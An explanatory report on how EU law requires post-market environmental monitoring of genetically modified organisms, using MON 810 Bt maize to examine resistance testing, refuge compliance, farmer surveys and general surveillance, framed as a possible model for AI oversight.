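# EU post-market environmental monitoring of GMOs as a model for AI oversight

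## What must a company monitor after releasing a GMO in the EU?

European Union law requires a company to monitor a genetically modified organism (GMO) once it is on sale, which is called post-market environmental monitoring (PMEM). A GMO is a living thing whose genes people have changed in ways that mating and natural recombination would not produce. The company must check whether the harms predicted before approval are turning out as predicted, and look for harms that nobody predicted. This has been EU law for more than twenty years. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires something comparable from companies that sell certain AI systems, but there is very little record yet of how that works in practice.

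The main rules are in *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), which covers the release of GMOs into the environment, both in trials and as products. The directive required EU member states to pass national laws that achieve its aims by 17 October 2002. Two later decisions add detail on how to design a monitoring plan (2002) and how to report the results (2009).

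### Why approval was not enough

Before applying to sell a GMO, a company must carry out an environmental risk assessment, which examines the harm the GMO might do to human health or the environment. It must also have run satisfactory field tests in ecosystems that the product could affect. The European Parliament and Council wanted developers to relax containment and enlarge the release gradually, taking each step only if the evidence from earlier ones allows it. Commercial sale is the last and largest step. A trial on a few plots cannot show what will happen when farmers grow the same crop across whole regions for a decade. Living organisms also reproduce and cross borders, and the legislators warned in the directive's preamble that the effects of releasing them may be irreversible.

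The Council of the European Union, where national ministers sit, made the clearest case for monitoring in its *Council Decision of 3 October 2002 establishing guidance notes supplementing Annex VII* (2002). It said that somebody has to confirm that the risk assessment was accurate, and that the assessment may have missed some effects. It added that some uncertain effects may appear only when releases are large.

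Other effects come late, or by a roundabout route. The directive sorts effects by cause (direct or indirect) and by timing (immediate or delayed). The Council's examples come from crops modified to kill insects:

- A direct effect comes from the GMO itself, with no chain of events in between. The toxin in the crop kills insects, possibly including species that were never its target, and their populations change.
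- An indirect effect comes through a chain of events. The pest becomes scarce, and this affects the animals that normally feed on it.
- An immediate effect shows while the release is going on.
- A delayed effect may show only later, or after the release has ended. The Council's example is the slow build-up of resistance among insects that keep encountering Bt toxin, an insecticidal protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*.

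Indirect effects also tend to be delayed, and they are harder to predict because the causal chain may involve several species. The directive also refers to cumulative long-term effects, which are the combined effects of many approvals on wildlife, soil fertility, the food chain, antibiotic resistance and the like. No assessment of a single product can fully capture these effects, and the Council wanted companies to treat monitoring for them as compulsory.

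### From application to sale

A company must plan its monitoring before it can sell a GMO. Under Article 13 of the directive, it applies to the competent authority (the national regulator) of the member state where it wants to market the GMO first. The application must contain the risk assessment, the proposed conditions of use and labelling, and a monitoring plan. The company writes the plan and proposes how long monitoring should last. This may differ from the length of the approval, which cannot exceed ten years for a first approval.

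The authority has 90 days to assess the application. If it is in favour, the European Commission and the authorities in other member states have 60 days to object. If no objection stands, the authority gives written consent, which is valid across the EU; otherwise, the decision moves to EU level. Under Article 19, every consent must include monitoring requirements, the duration of the monitoring plan and the duty to report. The consent may also place duties on sellers and growers, for instance to supply information on where the crop is growing. Member states must keep registers of those locations, partly to make monitoring possible. The European Commission's *About monitoring plans and reports* explains that the plan becomes part of the consent. A company that neglects its plan therefore breaches the terms on which it may sell.

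Once sales begin, Article 20 requires the company, now the consent holder, to carry out the monitoring prescribed in the consent and send its reports to the Commission and the national authorities. The results must be public. After the first monitoring period, the authority that took the original application may adapt the plan based on the reports.

Article 20 also requires the company to respond to new information about risk whenever it emerges, whether from its own monitoring, users or any other source. The company must immediately take the measures necessary to protect health and the environment, and must tell the authority. It must also revise the information and conditions in its original application. Information about a risk is enough to trigger these duties, so the company cannot wait for proof of harm.

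An authority that learns of a new risk after giving consent has 60 days to report on whether to amend or end the consent, and the other authorities may then object. A member state may provisionally restrict or ban the GMO on its own territory if it has detailed grounds based on new evidence or a reassessment of old evidence. To renew its consent, the company must apply at least nine months before the consent expires and include a report on the monitoring results. It may go on selling the GMO until the authorities decide. Each member state sets its own penalties for breaches, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

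### The two parts of a monitoring plan

The plan's content comes from an annex to the directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Annex VII Monitoring Plan* (2001). The annex sets two objectives, each with its own kind of monitoring.

Case-specific monitoring tests the risk assessment's assumptions about particular harms. It starts from a prediction, so the company knows what to measure and roughly where and when. Annex VII calls for it only "if necessary". The Council of the European Union took this to mean that a company may not need it where the assessment finds no risk or a negligible one. Even a harm that the assessment identifies belongs in the plan only if monitoring could help confirm or reject the assumption behind it.

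General surveillance looks for harms that the risk assessment did not predict. Every plan under Annex VII must include it. The Council described it as largely routine observation, a "look-see" approach, and expected it to run longer than case-specific monitoring and possibly cover a wider area. The Council conceded that planning for effects nobody can foresee is considerably more difficult. A company may rely on existing programmes, such as crop inspections, veterinary surveys or nature conservation schemes, but must explain how it will get the information.

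This division makes monitoring depend heavily on the risk assessment. If the assessors wrongly judge a harm negligible, the company has no obligation to test for it. Only general surveillance might then catch the mistake, using methods that weren't designed to detect that harm.

Under Annex VII, when monitoring detects a change, the next step is a further assessment of whether the GMO caused it. Insect numbers, for example, fall for many reasons, including weather and insecticides.

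### What a plan has to contain

The Council's 2002 decision turns these principles into a list of things for the company to settle in advance, starting with the parameters it will measure. For a Bt maize, the Council suggested measuring populations of the corn borer, the moth whose caterpillars the toxin is meant to kill. Other possible parameters are the spread of the crop beyond its fields, crossing with wild relatives, and changes in the number or mix of species nearby.

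To interpret these measurements, the company must compare them with a baseline, which describes conditions without the GMO. The company should establish the baseline before monitoring starts. Where the environment changes quickly from year to year, it can instead compare areas with the GMO to similar areas without it at the same time. The baseline may need to cover farming practice as well as nature. For a herbicide-tolerant crop, a fair comparison includes the herbicides that farmers already spray on conventional fields.

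The Council of the European Union asked that sampling use sound statistics and reference areas that properly represent the conditions of use. It noted that statistical analysis could show how many samples a company needs, and over what minimum period, to detect an effect of a given size. It did not say what size of effect a company must be able to detect, which leaves that choice to each company's plan and the regulator who approves it. A plan that looks complete may therefore still have little statistical power to detect a moderate change.

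Monitoring must last long enough to detect the delayed effects identified in the risk assessment. This might take days or months for modified microbes that clean up pollution, and years for some crops. If the GMO is likely to persist in the environment, monitoring may have to continue after the consent expires.

The plan must also state who does what. Consultants, seed sellers and farmers can all take on tasks, and the Council suggested including instructions for growers in the contract of sale. Member states may also do their own monitoring. The consent holder remains legally responsible for the plan and must gather the data from everyone involved and pass it on. Both the results and the methods need regular review, because a method may turn out to be inadequate for answering the question raised in the risk assessment.

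The list is less binding than its length suggests. The Council told regulators to judge a plan by whether it meets the directive's requirements, and expressly not by whether it strictly follows the guidance. It also allowed companies to take cost-effectiveness into account. The directive sets no interval for monitoring reports, so the plan must set one. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU body that assesses GMO risks, later gave applicants more detailed advice in its *Guidance on the Post-Market Environmental Monitoring (PMEM) of genetically modified plants* (2011). In the same document, EFSA suggested that the EU set up standardised, central reporting centres to make monitoring data easier to access.

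### Reports, and the rules for food and feed

For some years companies had no common format for their reports. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 13 October 2009 establishing standard reporting formats* (2009) introduced two, one for GMOs that farmers grow in the EU and one for other uses, chiefly imports for food, feed and processing. The consent holder must complete the report and justify in detail any omission of required information.

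The cultivation format has separate sections for general surveillance and case-specific monitoring. Under general surveillance, the company describes its methods and any outside networks it relies on, and reviews the scientific literature published during the period. It should show that the area it monitored is representative of the whole area under the crop. It should also follow up the main findings of earlier years, because a cumulative effect may be hard to see in a single season. The Commission also asked the company to evaluate whether its surveillance is adequate to detect direct, indirect, delayed and cumulative effects, and to name the places where it needs better data, such as field edges. A weakness of this arrangement is that the company selling the product is the first to judge whether its own surveillance was adequate.

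Most GM products on the EU market are food or feed, which have their own law, Regulation 1829/2003, but are subject to the same monitoring rules. To sell food or feed containing or consisting of GMOs, a company must submit a monitoring plan that conforms to Annex VII. The European Commission designed its report formats to serve both laws. A company may also need a separate plan for monitoring consumption if regulators want to check how people or animals use the product. For imported maize, soybean, oilseed rape and cotton, operators and the Commission developed a template for the environmental plan. According to the Commission, a committee of member states endorsed an annex to the template in April 2025 that describes the usual methods of general surveillance.

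### A Bt maize in the scheme

One example is MON 810, a maize that makes a Bt toxin against corn borers. Monsanto and later Bayer have filed monitoring reports on it for many years.

The risk assessment for Bt maize predicts that if corn borers feed on the toxin season after season, the few that carry resistance genes will survive and breed, and the toxin will gradually stop working. The usual countermeasure is a refuge, a plot of ordinary maize near the Bt maize, where susceptible insects survive and can mate with resistant ones. The assessment therefore assumes that refuges will keep resistance rare, and the company must check this assumption through case-specific monitoring.

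Bt maize illustrates the items on the Council's list. The parameter is how well corn borers from areas with the crop survive the toxin. The baseline is how susceptible corn borers were before the crop spread, or are in places without it. The time period runs to years, because resistance builds up over generations. The company may hire a laboratory for the tests, but it depends on farmers to plant the refuges, so the European Commission asks it to report how it has trained them. A maize modified only to tolerate a herbicide would need none of this, since it makes no Bt toxin.

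How other insects are monitored depends on the risk assessment. If the assessors identify a real risk to a particular butterfly, case-specific monitoring can test it. If they judge the risk negligible, the company may leave the butterfly to general surveillance, which covers everything else. There is no complete list of what that includes, but in its 2009 notes, the Commission suggests looking for new pests that replace the corn borer, maize plants that establish themselves outside the fields, or changes in how farmers cultivate. The company gathers observations from growers, usually by questionnaire, and from existing networks, and searches them for anything unusual.

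### Gene-edited plants

From 2028, the monitoring duty will no longer apply to every genetically modified plant. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) entered into force on 16 July 2026 and applies from 17 July 2028. Until then, the European Commission notes, the existing GMO rules continue to cover these plants. Under the new regulation, plants with changes that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding ("category 1") will no longer fall under GMO law, so companies will not have to monitor them. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to make a known insecticidal substance cannot qualify for category 1. Other gene-edited plants ("category 2") will still need a monitoring plan unless the applicant can justify not having one. The new regulation does not cover plants with genes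 from species they could not cross with, so Bt maizes such as MON 810 remain under the 2001 rules.

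## How well has monitoring for a predicted harm worked?

The longest-running test of case-specific monitoring in the EU is MON 810, the Bt maize described above. Farmers grew it on about 70,000 hectares in 2024, almost all in Spain. Monsanto, now part of Bayer, has reported every year since 2005 on whether corn borers are becoming resistant to the plant's Bt toxin, Cry1Ab, and EFSA has assessed the reports from the 2009 season onwards. The monitoring has found warning signs in one Spanish province, but the yearly test is too insensitive to show what they mean, and the company has been slow to improve it.

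### How refuges slow resistance

The company relies on the high-dose/refuge strategy. An insect has two copies of each gene, one from each parent. The strategy assumes that resistance is recessive, so an insect survives on Bt maize only if both copies are the resistant variant. For this to hold, the plants must contain enough toxin to kill insects with only one resistant copy.

The few insects with two copies of the resistance gene will survive, and if they mate with each other, all their young will be resistant. With a refuge nearby, most survivors mate with susceptible moths instead, so their young inherit only one copy and die if they feed on Bt maize.

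Growers with more than 5 hectares of Bt maize must plant a refuge at least 20% as large, within 750 metres (Messéan, Álvarez and colleagues, 2024, EFSA's *Assessment of the 2022 post‐market environmental monitoring report*). *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post‐market environmental monitoring report* (Messéan, Devos and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent compliance figures. Of 250 Spanish growers who answered the company's questionnaire in 2024, 196 said they had planted a refuge and 46 were exempt because they grew too little. The other eight should have planted one but did not, often because they saw no need or relied on a neighbour's ordinary maize.

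EFSA reports that 96.8% of farmers with more than 5 hectares complied, but this figure counts farmers who were exempt from planting a refuge as compliant. Of the 204 who had to plant one, 96.1% did. Both figures are high, but they rely on farmers' own answers. In Portugal, inspectors visited ten farms and found full compliance.

These percentages leave out clusters of small fields. The 5-hectare threshold applies to each grower, so ten neighbours with 4 hectares each could together grow 40 hectares of Bt maize with no obligation to plant a refuge. Corn borers there would face the same pressure to evolve resistance as on one large farm. EFSA considers refuges necessary in these clusters too, and since 2018 has asked for information systems that would help locate them. Messéan and colleagues concede that shared refuges have no clear legal framework and require several farmers to cooperate.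 Spain records the location of MON 810 plots every year through its farm-subsidy system, and plans to search past records for recurring clusters. The company has proposed making refuges a condition of EU farm payments, which would give public authorities a way to enforce them.

### The yearly test and the Girona results

At the end of each season, collectors search ordinary maize in north-eastern Spain, where MON 810 makes up about 60% of the maize, for caterpillars of the European and Mediterranean corn borers. Laboratories rear the caterpillars to adulthood, let them mate, and put the newly hatched larvae on food treated with purified Cry1Ab toxin. The dose should stop more than 99% of susceptible larvae from moulting to the next growth stage within seven days. Moult inhibition is the percentage of larvae that die or fail to moult. A low figure means that more larvae than expected withstood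 the toxin.

The European corn borer passed in 2024, with an average of 99.5%. This is only weakly reassuring, because the laboratory tested most of these larvae without the untreated controls it needed to interpret the result. The Mediterranean corn borer has fallen short of 99% in all three sampling zones for three years running:

| Season | Huesca | Girona | Navarra | Laboratory reference strain |
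|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 96.1% | 95.7% | 89.2% | 96.8% |
| 2023 | 96.0% | 93.1% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| 2024 | 96.8% | 91.8% | 97.5% | 99.0% |

In October 2021, Mediterranean corn borers caused unexpected damage to MON 810 in a field trial in Girona. The company investigated and concluded that the population had not become resistant, but that there were signs of resistance variants in the area. *Assessment of the 2021 post‐market environmental monitoring report* (Messéan, Álvarez and colleagues, 2023) called for more monitoring and for measures to limit any spread. The company added Girona to its yearly sampling in 2022. Fewer than 1 in 100 larvae are expected to moult despite the toxin in the yearly test, but about 4 in 100 from Girona did in 2022, and about 8 in 100 by 2024.

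The laboratory then took the Mediterranean larvae that had moulted and moved them onto MON 810 leaves. In 2024, two larvae from a single breeding cage in Girona moulted again, though neither completed its development. The company suggested that two of the wild insects in that cage had each carried a resistance variant. It could not check this because a parasite infection destroyed the colony.

Nobody has confirmed practical resistance in either species, meaning resistance strong enough to weaken the crop's protection in the field. None of the larvae tested in 2024 completed their development on MON 810 leaves, and the company received no complaints that the maize had lost its effect. But leaves are a severe test, because they contain more toxin than the stalks the caterpillars soon bore into. Messéan and colleagues conclude that a drop in susceptibility "cannot be excluded" in north-eastern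 Spain, and that resistance "may be evolving" around Girona.

The company does not think the results indicate resistance. For 2022 and 2023, it argued that the wild insects did not differ significantly from the laboratory reference strain. In 2024 they did, and the company cited the lack of a trend between 2016 and 2024 (r² = 0.064, p = 0.203). Those statistics match a single line fitted to 27 results, three zones in each of nine years. If the company pooled the zones in this way, it could easily have missed a decline in one province, especially as Girona has been included only since 2022.

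EFSA wants the company to use the reference strain only to check that the test is working, and to compare each zone separately with the expected 99%. The company has replaced its Mediterranean strain repeatedly since 2018 because of infections and inconsistent susceptibility to the toxin. EFSA also suspects that the test dose is too high, because the company derived it from insects in areas that already had a lot of Bt maize. If so, a result below 99% is harder to dismiss, and the dose may also be stopping some partly resistant insects.

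The decline in Girona would be weak evidence by itself, because Navarra's result rose by 9 points between 2022 and 2023, more than twice Girona's fall over the whole period. The low results in Girona are more worrying because they followed damage in the field, and because the two larvae that moulted on the leaves came from the same cage.

### How much resistance could the test miss?

EFSA wants the test to detect resistance variants by the time they make up 3% of the gene copies in a population. Naegeli, Birch and colleagues (2017), in *Annual post‐market environmental monitoring (PMEM) report*, explained that a higher limit could leave too little time for countermeasures. The detection limits for the last three seasons were:

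| Season | European corn borer: adults bred from | Detection limit | Mediterranean corn borer: adults bred from | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 328 | 5.5% | 1,182 | 2.9% |
| 2023 | 164 | 7.8% | 925 | 3.3% |
| 2024 | 166 | 7.8% | 1,036 | 3.1% |

In a footnote on the 2022 figures, Messéan and colleagues explain that a limit of 5.52% means resistance variants might go undetected until they reach that frequency. They do not give a formula, but every figure in the table fits a simple one:

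detection limit = 1/√N, where N is the number of adults bred from.

A plausible reason is that if a fraction q of gene copies are resistant and insects mate at random, a fraction q² of insects will have two resistant copies. A sample of N insects should then include N × q² resistant ones on average, which equals one when q = 1/√N. That is 7.8% for 166 adults and 3.1% for 1,036. Reaching 3% takes 1/0.03², or about 1,100 adults.

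On this reading, the limit is less protective than it sounds, because an expected count of one still leaves a 37% chance of finding none. At a frequency of 3%, it would take about 3,300 adults to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. EFSA adds that the figure for the European corn borer probably overstates how well the test works, because it assumes that all the adults in the breeding cages reproduced.

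The European corn borer test has not met the 3% detection limit since the current method began in 2016. The company aims to collect 1,000 caterpillars per species, but even if all of them survived to breed, the detection limit would be 3.2%. Many die in the laboratory, and only 36% of the European corn borers collected in 2024 reached adulthood. At that survival rate, the company would need about 3,100 caterpillars to reach 3%, but its collectors found 458. Of the 36 sites they searched, 32 had too few caterpillars to use. One reason may be that widespread Bt maize reduces corn borer numbers across a whole region, so a product's success can make it harder to monitor.

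EFSA's preferred alternative is the F2 screen, which uses inbreeding to expose hidden variants. Each family line can start from one wild female that has already mated. If she mated once, she and her mate contribute four copies of the gene. Suppose one of the four is resistant. None of their young can inherit two resistant copies, so the toxin would stop them all in the ordinary test, and the variant would go undetected. In an F2 screen, the laboratory mates brothers with sisters and tests the next generation. Half of these siblings carry the variant, so about one in 16 of their young inherits it from both parents and survives.

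The ordinary test depends on finding insects with two copies of the resistance variant, which are very rare when the variant is rare. The F2 screen can detect a single copy. EFSA recommends at least 100 lines, which would contain 400 gene copies. If every line bred successfully and the test worked perfectly, the screen would have a 95% chance of detecting a variant with a frequency of 0.75%. An F2 screen in 2016 found a resistance variant in Mediterranean corn borers from north-eastern Spain. The method takes more work than the ordinary test, but the company would not have to repeat it every year.

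### What the company did with EFSA's advice

EFSA has pressed for the 3% limit since 2016 and for F2 screens since 2018. The company has agreed to use F2 screens for the Mediterranean corn borer from 2025 to 2028, starting in Girona. EFSA also wants F2 screens for the European corn borer, because nobody has estimated how common resistance variants are in that species in north-eastern Spain.

Since 2021, EFSA has also asked the company to change how it follows up a suspicious result. The company first retests the larvae that moulted, although the toxin has already weakened them. It breeds from their siblings, to see whether the trait is inherited, only if the larvae moult again. The US Environmental Protection Agency recommends skipping the retest and testing the siblings' young. Messéan, Álvarez and colleagues (2025) warned in *Assessment of the 2023 post‐market environmental monitoring report*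 that the retest could lead the company to underestimate resistance.

The plan for responding to resistance is also vague. The version in force for the 2023 season called for "appropriate" pest management as soon as anyone suspected resistance, but didn't define suspected resistance or name the measures. Messéan and colleagues suggested measures including larger refuges, other forms of pest control and a halt to sales in the affected region. A 2025 update clarified what counts as suspected resistance, but EFSA still found too little detail on what the company would do and when. In Girona, the company responded in 2024 with routine monitoring and advice to farmers, which EFSA considered insufficient. EFSA wanted the company to search MON 810 fields for damage and to warn local farmers that resistance variants might be present.

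Messéan and colleagues write that in many cases the company explained why a recommendation was not feasible, often without offering an alternative. EFSA disagrees with these explanations but can only advise. The European Commission and the national authorities can compel a change, but so far they have mostly used persuasion. The Commission has asked the company what it was doing about EFSA's recommendations, and Spain has organised meetings on the monitoring plan.

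The consent dates from 1998, before the current directive. The company drew up its own resistance plan and offered to report the results. Regulators could set stricter terms when renewing the consent, but the renewal application was still pending in August 2025, sixteen years after EFSA gave its opinion on it.

The reporting cycle is also slow. For the 2024 season, the company submitted its report on 21 November 2025, the Commission asked EFSA to assess it on 30 January 2026, and EFSA published its assessment on 3 August 2026. By then farmers had harvested another crop and were growing the next, in a region where corn borers produce two generations a year. EFSA's assessment of the 2021 damage in Girona came out in December 2023, more than two years later. The company can act without waiting for EFSA, but outside scrutiny comes too late to affect the following season.

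### Butterflies, moths and the limits of case-specific monitoring

Case-specific monitoring of MON 810 covers only insect resistance. Environment agencies in Europe argued in 2013 that such monitoring is generally too narrow, because companies rate most risks as negligible and so monitor almost none of them. The effect of MON 810 pollen on protected butterflies and moths is a good test of that argument.

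Maize pollen drifts onto nearby wild plants, where caterpillars of other species may eat it along with the leaves. EFSA's modelling indicated that the pollen could harm species with very high or extreme sensitivity to Cry1Ab. EFSA calls this risk largely hypothetical because nobody has identified such a species, though scientists have tested few species that are not pests. As a precaution, EFSA recommended a 20-metre gap between MON 810 and protected habitats where sensitive species might live.

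The company's report for 2024 has no specific information on harm to these insects or on whether farmers leave the gap. EFSA covers the subject under general surveillance, the part of monitoring meant for unpredicted harms, even though its own modelling describes how this harm would occur.

Spain supported such gaps in principle, but after studying the question concluded that they are not currently feasible. Messéan and colleagues report several reasons:

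- There is too little information on where the species live and how sensitive they are to Cry1Ab.
- It is unclear which protected areas are relevant to maize growing. Thirteen butterfly and moth species of EU importance live in Spain's Natura 2000 sites (part of the EU's network of protected areas), but the quality of the data varies by species and region.
- No law requires a gap, and none specifically bans GM crops in protected areas.

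Testing more species would also be difficult, since there are no standard methods for rearing many of them in a laboratory.

These obstacles are real, and restricting farmers across a region to protect a species that may not exist would be hard to justify. But the case supports the agencies' argument, because the risk remains hypothetical partly for lack of data, and the company has little reason to collect data on a hypothetical risk. EFSA has said the company can avoid the restrictions by showing that no highly sensitive species live beside MON 810 fields near protected habitats, but the company has not done so. In 2025, EFSA listed isolation measures or data collection among its urgent needs. A year later, it asked only for an evaluation of whether isolation is needed and feasible.

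## Can general surveillance find harms that nobody predicted?

General surveillance of MON 810 has found no unexpected harm since Monsanto began it voluntarily in 2005. The company questions farmers, collects complaints and searches the scientific literature. These methods can pick up harms that farmers notice on their own land or that scientists choose to study. None of them measures wildlife around the fields, so two decades without a finding are weak evidence that wildlife there has not been harmed.

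### What to measure when the harm is unknown

General surveillance has no predicted harm to start from, and public bodies have disagreed about how a company should decide what to measure.

EFSA's *Opinion of the Scientific Panel on Genetically Modified Organisms* (2006) concluded that general surveillance cannot be driven by hypotheses. The company should instead look for any unusual change in the regions where farmers grow the crop, especially where exposure is highest. It must then work out whether the change is harmful and whether it is connected with the GMO. If the company suspects a link, a separate study designed to test it is needed.

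Each step is difficult. Farmland changes constantly, so an effect counts as unusual only if it falls outside the normal range. Someone then has to decide whether it is harmful. Establishing the cause may be harder still. For human health, EFSA thought it very difficult to separate the effects of a GM plant from those of people's genes, lifestyle and environment. *Challenges in the environmental monitoring of genetically modified plants*, which discusses a similar duty in Swiss law, argues that monitoring can only partly reduce the uncertainty left after a risk assessment.

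Some contributors to EFSA's consultation wanted general surveillance to test the hypothesis that the crop causes no harm. EFSA replied that this would require detailed studies of selected indicators. It considered the effort disproportionate and pointed out that the studies could still miss harm to a species nobody had selected.

The environment agencies of Austria and Switzerland and Germany's nature conservation agency took a different view in *Monitoring of Genetically Modified Organisms* (Züghart, Raps and colleagues, 2011). They accepted that nobody can monitor everything, but wanted companies to choose indicators in advance. A company could choose them by tracing how the crop might affect its surroundings, by taking up scenarios from the risk assessment that case-specific monitoring left out, or by starting from what the law protects, such as rare insects near maize fields. Butterflies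 exposed to Bt maize pollen, for example, would be a sensible indicator even if the assessors had rated the risk as negligible.

The agencies also wanted companies to track where GM plants and their toxins end up, because it is otherwise hard to link an environmental change to a particular crop. But EFSA considered routine tracking a poor use of resources, since the presence of a GM plant is not in itself a harm.

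EFSA and the agencies disagreed less about indicators than it seems. EFSA also wanted surveillance to begin where harm was most likely and to use suitable indicators, which requires some idea of what might go wrong. The agencies' approach has a clear advantage for harms that people can partly foresee. Britain's Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment had described effects of this kind in 2004, which arise when farmers grow a crop on a much larger scale or when several GM crops interact. An assessment of one product cannot predict these effects well, but it can suggest where to look. A list of indicators helps detect a completely unexpected harm only if the harm happens to affect one of them.

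### Asking farmers

General surveillance for MON 810 has centred on a farmer questionnaire. For the 2024 season, an agricultural data company surveyed 250 Spanish growers in two rounds, in July 2024 and January 2025. The response rate was 38.3%, which implies that the company approached about 650 growers. The 250 respondents grew 4,225 hectares of MON 810, 6.1% of the Spanish total. They answered questions about cultivation, pests and crop performance, and the company found no sign of harm to health or the environment.

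EFSA recommended farmer questionnaires in 2006 because farmers know their own fields and can compare a GM crop with what they grew before. One farmer's impression may be wrong, but a pattern across many answers could be informative. Züghart and colleagues thought questionnaires were useful for tracking pests, weeds and pesticide use, but insisted that they could not replace scientific measurements.

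The company revised the questions in 2022, but Messéan and colleagues still found too little in them about surrounding habitats and wildlife, crop rotation, and new pests. They also objected that the company had surveyed no Portuguese growers for three seasons in a row. The company relied instead on government inspections and surveys there, which mostly cover compliance and farmers' opinions.

### What an absence of reports means

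Suppose a harm affects a share p of the farms growing MON 810. The chance that a random sample of 250 farms contains no affected farm is (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%. If no farmer in the sample reports the harm, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 1.2%. Dividing three by the sample size gives approximately the same bound.

The surveyed farms grew an average of 16.9 hectares of MON 810. If that is typical, Spain has about 4,100 such farms, and a harm could be present on nearly 50 of them without appearing in the survey. The bound is much looser within individual regions:

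| Region | Farmers surveyed | 95% upper bound if none reports a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Aragon and Catalonia | 185 | 1.6% |
| Navarra | 31 | 9% |
| Extremadura | 25 | 11% |
| Castilla-La Mancha | 7 | 35% |
| Andalusia | 2 | 78% |
| All Spain | 250 | 1.2% |

These figures assume that the sample was random and that every affected farmer would notice and report the harm. About six in ten of the farmers approached did not take part, and they may differ from those who did. The assumption about noticing and reporting matters more. If only one affected farmer in ten would notice and report the harm, the national bound rises to 12%. If only one in a hundred would, the survey cannot rule out that the harm is present on every farm.

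The survey therefore offers more reassurance about some types of harm than others. Most farmers would notice a failing crop or sick livestock, but few would notice a decline in a moth they had never identified.

The company has collected more than 4,100 questionnaires since 2006. Pooling them would lower the upper bound to about 0.07%, but only for a harm that had occurred at a steady rate. A harm that builds up slowly would show mainly in the latest seasons. More questionnaires would not help detect a harm that farmers cannot see.

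### Complaints and scientific papers

Any grower can report a problem to the companies that sell MON 810 seed, so the complaint system does not depend on a sample. Spain's plant breeders' association compiles the complaints and recorded 436 in 2024, mostly about issues such as seed quality or yield. According to the company, none concerned the performance of the Bt trait. That finding depends partly on how the complaints were classified, because a poor yield can have many causes, including insect damage.

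The complaint system is mainly meant to detect when the maize stops protecting itself against corn borers. Farmers should report damage that is "higher than expected", a criterion that Messéan and colleagues consider too vague. They also note that 86% of surveyed farmers who reported high corn borer pressure could not tell the European species from the Mediterranean one. This would make it harder to follow up a complaint from an area such as Girona, where only the Mediterranean species has shown signs of resistance. EFSA has asked for more information about the complaint system since 2016 and says it still cannot judge how well the system works.

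A more basic weakness of the system is that farmers have little reason to report unpredicted environmental harms. They have good reason to complain when their maize fails, because they lose money, but they may not think to tell the seed company if they notice fewer insects in a hedgerow.

Literature searches can cover effects beyond the farm. The company searched two scientific databases and the websites of relevant organisations for work published between June 2024 and May 2025. Of the 455 publications it found, it judged five relevant, one on food or feed safety and four on the environment. EFSA had already assessed two of the five after the previous year's search, so only three were new. The company concluded that none of them changed the risk assessment, and EFSA agreed that they revealed no new hazard.

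But EFSA found that the company had not properly justified some exclusions or fully explained how it judged the reliability of studies. In one case, the company did not contact a study's authors when the study's relevance was unclear. These faults matter when a search discards about 99% of what it finds. Even without them, a search can find a harm only if somebody has already studied it and the company uses the right search terms.

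### Teosinte, a change the questionnaire missed

Teosinte is a wild relative of maize that has become a weed in some Spanish maize fields. EFSA first assessed its presence in Spain and France in 2016, eighteen years after the EU approved MON 810. Teosinte and maize can interbreed, so a hybrid could inherit MON 810's Bt gene. If the toxin produced by that gene protected the hybrid from caterpillars, the hybrid might survive better than ordinary teosinte and become a more troublesome weed.

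EFSA considers this risk negligible because harm would require an unlikely series of events. Spain has found no hybrids of teosinte and MON 810 in the field. Its yearly surveys show that teosinte persists in parts of Aragon, Catalonia and Navarra but stays mainly within maize fields, with no stable populations in the wild. Scientists still don't know how well hybrids would survive, and a Spanish-French research project began studying this in 2025.

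The questionnaire has contributed very little to this knowledge. It covers weeds in general but doesn't mention teosinte, so a farmer's answer cannot show whether the plant is present. EFSA has asked for a question about teosinte since 2021. It has also asked the company to cover teosinte in its literature searches, but the 2024 search terms did not include it. The search still found one relevant paper, but it could have missed others. The company maintains that teosinte is irrelevant to the risk assessment and that further reporting would add little.

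The company may be right about the size of the risk, but teosinte changed the environment around an approved crop. Government surveys tracked the change, while the company's questionnaire left it out, even after the 2022 revision. A fixed questionnaire tends to cover what its designers already had in mind. General surveillance needs a way to add questions quickly when someone else discovers something new.

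### Why existing networks have not filled the gap

Europe already has many programmes that count birds, butterflies and bees or test soil and water. Using them for general surveillance, as the 2001 directive allows, would avoid the cost of new programmes and extend surveillance beyond the farm.

Germany tried general surveillance with MON 810. In April 2007, its regulator suspended sales of the seed until Monsanto submitted a suitable monitoring plan. Monsanto disputed the legal basis, but in December it agreed to conduct a yearly review of information published by five networks covering game animals, birds, butterflies, honey bees and soil.

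Monsanto's *2008 German Network Monitoring* (2009) reported that hare numbers had dipped slightly in 2007 across all regions, whereas farmers grew MON 810 mainly in the north-east. Farmland birds were declining, and ornithologists blamed irrigation, climate change and the loss of grassland, among other causes. Monsanto noted that the ornithologists had not listed GM crops. It also compared maps of three butterfly species with the locations of MON 810 fields and saw no link.

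MON 810 covered only 0.15% of Germany's maize area and 0.026% of its arable land. Monsanto did not expect any visible effect and treated the exercise as practice for larger plantings. If hares were spread evenly over arable land, losing every hare in the MON 810 fields would reduce the total by only 0.026%. The ornithologists' list of causes was also weak evidence, because their programme was not designed to study GM crops.

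Züghart and colleagues judged that the German attempt had failed. Nobody had arranged access to the networks' data beforehand or made sure that the programmes could detect effects of MON 810. Under the agreement, Monsanto would request raw data only if there were sound scientific indications of harm. So the detailed local comparisons that might have revealed a harm would have begun only after other evidence of it had appeared.

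The plant biotechnology companies then looked for suitable networks across the EU. *The use of existing environmental networks for the post-market monitoring of GM crops* (Smets, Alcalde and colleagues, 2014) identified 205 networks, analysed 144 of them, and concluded that they could serve only as secondary tools, to provide baseline information. Most of the authors worked for companies that would have to pay for more ambitious monitoring, so they had an interest in this result. But the EU Monitoring Working Group's *Applicability of existing EU monitoring programmes and data infrastructure schemes* had reached a similar conclusion in 2008, that no programme identified so far would meet the needs of GMO monitoring without some adaptation.

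In 2025, Spain reviewed the networks that collect data on pollinators in the north-east, where most of the maize is MON 810. An effect should be much easier to detect there than in Germany, but the review found no suitable network. The networks lacked data on maize growing, did not record locations precisely enough, and could not link a change in the environment to MON 810. Spain is now studying whether it could adapt some of them. Its farm-subsidy records of MON 810 plots already contain some of the missing information.

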